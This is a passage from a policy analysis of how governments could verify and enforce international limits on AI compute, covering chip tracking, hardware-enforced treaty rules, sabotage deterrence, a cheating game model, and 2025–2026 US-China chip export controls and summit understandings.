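| Joint approval | Block a large training run until several governments sign | Speculative |

Inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in, whereas most of the other methods surveyed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) need years of research. Inspectors would count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because so few factories make advanced chips. A registry of these chips would work like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of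 uranium and plutonium, except that chips don't give off radiation that border guards can detect.

Counting chips does not show how they are used. To check a limit on training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a log of its work and show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a forbidden run would take 1 million, the owner has to account for more than 6.2 million, or 86%. Inspectors could test the log by re-running some of the work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. Another option is to slow the connections between a group of chips and the outside world, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but cannot take part efficiently in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor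 changes to existing technology.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

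Some AI chips can already count their own operations, but engineers designed these counters to find faults, not to enforce treaties. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Ansari thinks these chips would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find later.

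Inspectors would also have to check that factories were producing the agreed chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests examining one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices into its output, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). Examining one in 200 would raise that to over 99%.

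Finding undeclared sites is mainly a job for national intelligence agencies, which Aarne and Petrie expect to report suspicions to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. Both methods have been used for other agreements and could reveal things that satellite images can't show.

### False alarms and missed breaches

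Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only in tests where nobody was trying to hide anything. If the software were wrong about 5% of forbidden jobs and 5% of permitted ones, and one job in 1,000 were forbidden, then for every 1,000 jobs it would probably catch the forbidden one but also raise about 50 false alarms. Inspectors with access to the data centre could investigate every alarm, but a foreign government watching from outside would have to decide which to believe.

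The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes two kinds of monitoring error in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence. Or it might miss a new method that needs few chips. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although American agencies had been following Chinese AI for years.

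### Why detection gets harder

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide to. Its main example is a ban on training above a threshold, but governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development. Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse and six difficult to reverse. The other four, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, are reversible.

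Breaches would be harder to detect if chips spread to more places. Barnett considers chips fairly concentrated today, although most of the world's compute is already outside the largest sites. If many chips end up in unrecorded locations, governments may never find them all. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller data centres if methods for training one model across several distant sites improved.

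Better algorithms make a breach harder to detect because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training an equally capable model in the same time two years from now would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips in one place, but 28 would fit in a small room.

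The problem is worse once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. This is the main reason Barnett wants controls on training, before the model exists.

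Barnett gives no dates for any of this. He thinks nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do, so governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. He recommends that they act early, for instance by requiring location checks on new chips and exchanging the addresses of major data centres.

Governments can require new features on chips only while a few companies in a few countries make them. Ansari's rough estimate is that this leverage will last until some time between 2032 and 2036, and that if work on secure counters had started in April 2026, chips with them would be common between late 2031 and early 2034. The chips might arrive in time, but there is little room for delay. In Li Gan's model, effective monitoring costs more as compute grows, which is another reason to start early.

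### The threat of sabotage

Detection deters a breach only if punishment follows. Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, relies on the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an escalation ladder for carrying out that threat, from covert sabotage to possible attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the side seeking dominance a chance to stop before the next.

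Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, while under MAIM the rivals act first. This matters because an attack is less tempting when retaliation is more likely, as a formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. Suppose a nuclear attacker gains *V* if its first strike disarms the enemy, which has probability *π*. Otherwise it suffers damage *D*, and it loses *I* in either case. The attack is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *D* is 100, *I* is 5 and *π* is 50%, *V* has to be more than 110. If *π* is only 10%, so that retaliation is more likely, *V* has to be more than 950.

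The same paper assumes that whoever wins the race to artificial general intelligence and keeps control of it will dominate everyone else, leaving nobody able to retaliate. If that is right, rivals have to stop the project before it succeeds, when they have the least evidence of what it can do.

The clearest trigger for an attack that Hendrycks and his co-authors name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that such a recursion leaves rivals very little time to respond. He adds that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. A fait accompli on a border, such as the seizure of a small piece of land, creates the same difficulty.

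*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that most projections give rivals months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. It also argues that a threat can work without an exact line, since American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But taking down a power grid is a distinct act that a government can avoid. AI companies are already automating more of their research each year, so a government that wanted to stay on the safe side of a vague line would not know when to tell them to stop.

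Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay an AI project. If a model is damaged, its developers can go back to a saved copy. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never stopped them.

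*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organisation RAND, raises another problem, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja: a state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and its rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project. Giving up is worth 0, while carrying on is worth an expected 10, minus whatever else the state loses by trying. The threat works only if those other losses exceed 10.

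Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would raise that cost, because the government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. If it protected the project anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a race, but a government that valued superintelligence highly enough would still carry on.

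Protecting the data centres could make matters worse. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid making AI projects much harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want a more resilient AI industry, so that rivals would have less to gain from a conflict.

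According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Arnold doubts that the two sides could see enough, and he thinks spying on American laboratories is currently easier than spying on Chinese ones. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a mistake does more harm if a side plans to attack on the basis of such information.

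They hope that the threat will push states to accept inspections, which would give each state better information later. Abecassis considers this circular, because rivals would need that information first to know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could avoid this problem by using a different threat, such as restricting trade, to get the inspections.

Researchers disagree about whether sabotaging a rival's AI project would be self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as a response to it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn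 a short lead into a decisive one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, the sabotage would be an attack on a project that would not have led to dominance.

### Small breaches and third parties

Kuwait recovered its territory because a coalition fought for it. MAIM requires less of other countries, since each would be protecting itself. If a project would let its owner dominate the world, every other power has a reason to stop it. But few have the means, and each may hope that another will take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

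A small country could not count on this kind of help. If a great power seized a data centre there, other powers might be no worse off, so they would have no need to act in self-defence. Only a promise to defend every party's share would protect the small country, and that promise would be believable only if someone strong was willing to keep it.

Sabotage is also a poor answer to a small breach. Suppose a power installs 5% more chips than it agreed to, which does its rival 2 units of harm. Sabotaging them carries a 10% risk of a war that would do the rival 50 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 units. The rival does better to tolerate the extra chips, and the same is true of the next 5%. The threat of sabotage is believable against a bid for dominance, but it does little to protect a precise division of chips.

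A treaty could provide milder penalties. If one side added 100,000 chips, the treaty might allow the other to add the same number, or suppliers might stop shipments until the extra chips were gone. Export controls already give the United States some power to stop shipments. Matching the increase requires only that the breach be detected, but it helps a power that can get more chips, which would be harder for China than for the United States.

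Aarne and Petrie suggest a response to a common ambiguous case, in which a government says it has lost some chips and its rival suspects it of hiding them. If the chips need a licence to run, the authorities can refuse to renew the licences of the missing ones. This would prevent a government that had hidden the chips from using them, without harming one that had really lost them.

### Chip rules that no government can change alone

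Aarne and Petrie go further and propose building the treaty's rules into the chips. A second processor in a sealed case would sit beside each AI chip and block forbidden work, such as a training run above an agreed size. It would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority of them, had signed them with their cryptographic keys. If a government denounced the treaty, these processors would still block forbidden work on its chips. The government would have to manufacture ordinary chips again to escape the rules, which would give the other parties time to respond.

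Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, perhaps a month at first, so that nobody could keep using an old version. But a party could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority could extend the old rules, or that chips could fall back on a stricter basic set that still allowed everyday uses. With only three signatories, though, any two could use their majority against the third.

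Voting has a similar weakness. If changes need 7 votes out of 10, a state with only 3 votes cannot stop the others from passing a rule aimed at its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto. Countries that don't trust each other's engineers could each supply a guard processor for every chip, and the chip would stop if the processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie say an increase in overhead from 5% to 10%, for example, would not be fatal to the idea.

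None of these mechanisms exists yet. Ansari rates the sealed guard processor as needing R&D, and rates joint control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype. The rules would not bind the millions of chips already in use. Governments may see a foreign signature on their own computers as an attack on their sovereignty, and nuclear inspectors have never had the power to switch off a reactor from abroad. A flaw in the design would be especially dangerous, because a state that found it could remove the limits on its own chips while all other states' chips remained restricted.

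### When would cheating pay?

In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie work out when two powers, or two blocs, would keep an agreement like this. Both have already joined, and each can either comply or cheat in secret. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, both race. The model uses four values:

- Each side gets 1 as long as both comply.
- A side that wins the race gets *W*.
- A side that loses the race gets 0, and both get 0 if the race ends in catastrophe, which has probability *d*.
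- If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability *q*.

A side that cheats can therefore expect *W* × (1 − *d*) × *q*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Verification works by lowering *q*. If the other side discovers the breach at once, *q* is close to 50%, and the longer the breach stays hidden, the higher *q* rises.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. At those values, cheating is worthwhile only for a side with more than a 74% chance of winning. The table shows how much this threshold depends on the assumptions.

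| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 35% | Cheating never pays |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement and the risk is 10%, even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. Cheating never pays once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/*W*, which is a third when *W* is 1.5. (The appendix prints this limit as 1/*W*, but that does not follow from its own condition.)

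The model assumes that the agreement is worth the same to both sides, but an unequal division of compute might not be. If it were worth only 0.8 to the weaker side, that side would cheat once its chance of winning passed 59%, instead of 74%. The stronger side might not join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race could expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from staying out, compared with 1 from the agreement. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

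Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model simplifies by treating losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would rather be dominated by other people than destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, cheating would be worthwhile above 68% in their main example. They also acknowledge that the model must be wrong when the risk of catastrophe is very high, because a side that was sure to win could slow down and make its project safer.

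Their model also doesn't distinguish small breaches from large ones, and any detected cheating ends the agreement. Real governments would have to deal with a refused inspection or a few thousand undeclared chips without abandoning the whole agreement. Aarne and Petrie think an offender could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, but discovering one secret data centre would make its rival wonder how many others there were.

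## Chip limits and US-China talks so far

The United States and China have no agreement on compute. The closest thing to a dividing line between them is the American limits on exporting AI chips to China. Washington has changed these limits, or the related rules for other countries, seven times since it first set them in October 2022. This makes them unlike a settled border, which both governments would expect to stay the same and companies on each side would plan around.

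| Date | Administration | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Sets the first thresholds | Starting point |
| October 2023 | Biden | Covers chips with slower connections and some weaker chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden | Announces quotas for most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump | Drops the quotas | Looser |
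| July and August 2025 | Trump | Agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Trump | Considers licences for the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Trump | Restricts rented chips and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The rules therefore changed every seven months on average, even without counting controls on memory chips, chip-making machinery and blacklisted companies. A Chinese company that takes two years to build a data centre could expect about three rule changes in that time.

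### Thresholds that designers could aim at

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, calculates a chip's performance score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

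In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added limits for weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began. The rule shaped much of the design of these chips, as a tonnage limit had shaped the 10,000-ton cruisers of the 1920s.

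The H20 was much slower at calculation than the H100 but moved data to and from its memory faster, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government promised licences in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. Companies adjusted to each threshold much as they would to a tax rule, by looking for what it didn't cover.

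### A cap tied to American sales

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences for these exports, but it now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

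The rule does cap shipments to China based on American sales. An exporter must certify that its total shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau will be no more than half of its shipments of that product to US customers. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply in a way that would harm US security.

The cap resembles a treaty ratio, but it applies to each product separately. When American customers switch to newer chips, the American total for the H200 stops growing, and so does the number China may buy. Meanwhile, American customers keep adding chips that China can't buy at all. An exporter could also inflate the Chinese allowance by selling more H200s in the US. The cap doesn't guarantee China any chips, since BIS can still refuse any application.

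Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). If all ten had bought the maximum, China would have gained 750,000 chips, or about 17% of its estimated compute. The cap would have required American customers to receive 1.5 million chips first.

Stan reports that very few H200s had reached China by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent noted "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" and linked it to their effort to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

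By then Beijing was keeping H200s out of China, while Washington was willing to sell a limited number. Beijing apparently wanted its companies to stop depending on American chips. It also had a bargaining reason to refuse. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, some experts had seen an earlier ban as a possible tactic for getting better chips, and Washington then approved the H200. Like Schelling's negotiator who comes down from 50% to 49%, Washington had given the other side a reason to expect another concession. Bessent called the H200 limit a "very firm line", but a buyer who remembered the H20 might reasonably wait to see if the limit moved again.

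### What Washington tightened before Shenzhen

A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to restrict this. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes four main changes:

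- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted one.
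- BIS formally repealed most of the January 2025 quota rule.

The limit on rented compute is 12 million points on BIS's scale, equal to about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and most of these are probably in data centres above the limit.

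Part of the pressure for the rule came from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, the wish to keep good relations with China delayed the restriction but did not prevent it.

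Under the November rule, Washington claims authority over American technology in a Malaysian data centre because of where the chip comes from and where the customer has its headquarters. China's foreign ministry calls this "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither government claims a right to the data centres on the other's soil, but they disagree about who may decide what happens in data centres in third countries. A settlement that gave each power the compute on its own soil would not resolve that dispute.

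### The quotas that lasted four months

The AI diffusion rule, which BIS announced on 13 January 2025, came closer than any other measure to dividing the world's compute. It sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost none |
| Middle | More than 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027 |
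| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | No sales |

A middle-group country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and technology. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota. A company that met strict security standards could get up to 320,000 chips over two years outside its country's quota. Cloud companies based in top-group countries could build abroad under a general permit if they kept at least 75% of their advanced compute in that group and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

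BIS also added a control on certain advanced trained models whose owners had not released them. Without it, a company could have trained a model in the United States and sent a copy to a country that could not buy the chips.

Countries in the middle group objected to both the limits and the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. Two European commissioners complained the same day that the rule restricted some members' access to chips, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally that borders Ukraine, had a quota, while neighboring Germany, part of the same single market, had none. Nvidia also opposed the rule, and critics warned that countries short of American chips would turn to China.

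Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster note that the administration promised a replacement but never fully worked it out. The quotas stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

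The number 50,000 was simple and conspicuous, but the countries it applied to had no say in choosing it and got little in return. Japan in 1922 and the countries without nuclear weapons had at least won concessions for accepting less. A middle-group country got only permission to buy what it had been able to buy before. Many of these countries were friendly to the United States and not competing with it to lead in AI, so their objections suggest that inequality can cause trouble even among partners. Still, the quotas were dropped after a change of president, before anyone had to comply with them, so the rule is weak evidence of how such a division would work.

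### How China has answered

China first responded by making its own chips. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, but each American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. An export limit can therefore widen the compute gap for a few years while reducing the power of the country that set it.

China has also restricted materials that other countries need. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it did the same for seven rare earths, which are metals used in powerful magnets. That October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. China would have judged export applications for use in advanced chips case by case, much as BIS would soon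 judge applications for H200s.

Each side had shown that it could hurt the other, and Trump and Xi then reached a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China's earlier rare-earth controls and the American limits on chips stayed in place.

In principle, China rejects the idea that some countries should have less AI than others. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. China argues this partly because it is behind and wants restrictions lifted, but it has repeated the argument to many governments and would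 find it awkward to abandon.

An equal limit on training runs would fit this principle. Beijing would find it much harder to sign a document that fixed its compute at one seventh of America's. Japan's leaders had less explicit principles to defend in 1922, and the naval ratio they accepted still became a political grievance.

### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In May the two sides discussed AI safety standards but reached no agreement on them. The US trade representative said afterwards that they had not discussed chip export controls, Stan reports.

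In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts, which are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

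Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two governments' accounts of the November meeting differ more.

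| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump said both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" | Xi said both countries should guard against AI's safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent said humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning the military |
| Next step | No details of how either understanding would work | An action plan for the whole relationship |

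Trump said "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes no agreement on guardrails or military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

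None of these understandings caps the number of chips, limits training runs or assigns either side a share of compute. A government could keep every promise it made in 2026 and still build as many data centres as it liked. The dialogue could one day discuss limits on compute, and the incident channel could help clear up a false alarm about a secret project.

### Denial and acceptance

The United States sets its limits on chip sales to China without China's consent and changes them when its own interests or politics change. The limits have probably helped to preserve the American lead, since Nvidia's sales show that Chinese companies wanted its chips, and Huawei has not been able to make enough to replace them. A supporter of the limits could argue that a rival with a seventh of the compute is less dangerous than an equal one, whatever it thinks of the arrangement.

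But a limit of this kind gives China no reason to stop trying to get round it. China has not promised to comply, so it breaks no agreement if it gains the use of another 100,000 chips through smuggling or rented servers, or if a breakthrough in its own chip-making ends the limit's effect. In a status quo settlement, by contrast, each side would hold back partly because it expected the other to do so. The US would also have to give up at least the freedom to tighten the limits whenever it chose.

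China's reaction to the November rule suggests that it already sees some kind of limit on new chip controls. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet none of the published AI commitments forbids new chip controls. The two governments therefore disagree about what their agreement covers, whether Beijing thought the truce implied a general promise not to make things worse or simply found this a useful complaint.

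### Which line could both sides share?

The military understanding has some features of a good focal point. It is the same for both countries, it contains no number, and "no major military action without a human" is easy to remember. It also builds on a November 2024 agreement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The understanding is weak because neither side could easily detect a breach. A strike looks the same from outside whether an officer weighed the evidence or just pressed a button after a machine had chosen the target. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major" military operations, which are very different rules, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Generals also have their own reasons to stay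 in command. The understanding may therefore last mainly because it requires little that either military was not already inclined to do.

The trade truce requires more of both governments. Each has suspended a measure it had already announced and could bring back, so each has something to lose. Breaches are fairly easy to see, because companies must know about an export rule to obey it, and importers notice when shipments stop. A government could still cheat quietly, for instance by processing licences slowly. The White House said in September that the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the United States could raise this complaint because it could count what arrived.

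The truce's main defect is that it is short. In September the leaders extended it by only two months, so it expires in January 2027. Suppose each side gains 1 unit a month from the truce and could gain 3 at once by breaking it. With two months left, keeping the truce is worth only 2, so each side would gain more by breaking it. If both expected it to last a year, keeping it would be worth 12. A short extension preserves bargaining power, but it also gives both sides less reason to keep the truce.

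The truce is still the better candidate for a first shared line, because both governments have acknowledged it, can roughly check compliance and can punish a breach without violence. They could extend it to compute by agreeing to add no new controls on chips or the materials for making them. Neither would have to say how much compute the other deserved. China would have to stop answering the existing American limits with new controls of its own, but it would not have to endorse those limits.

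To fix their shares of compute, the United States and China would first have to choose a date to count from. The United States would want a date after 19 November 2026, when its limits on rented chips are in force, and China would want one before those limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to decide whether to continue the truce.
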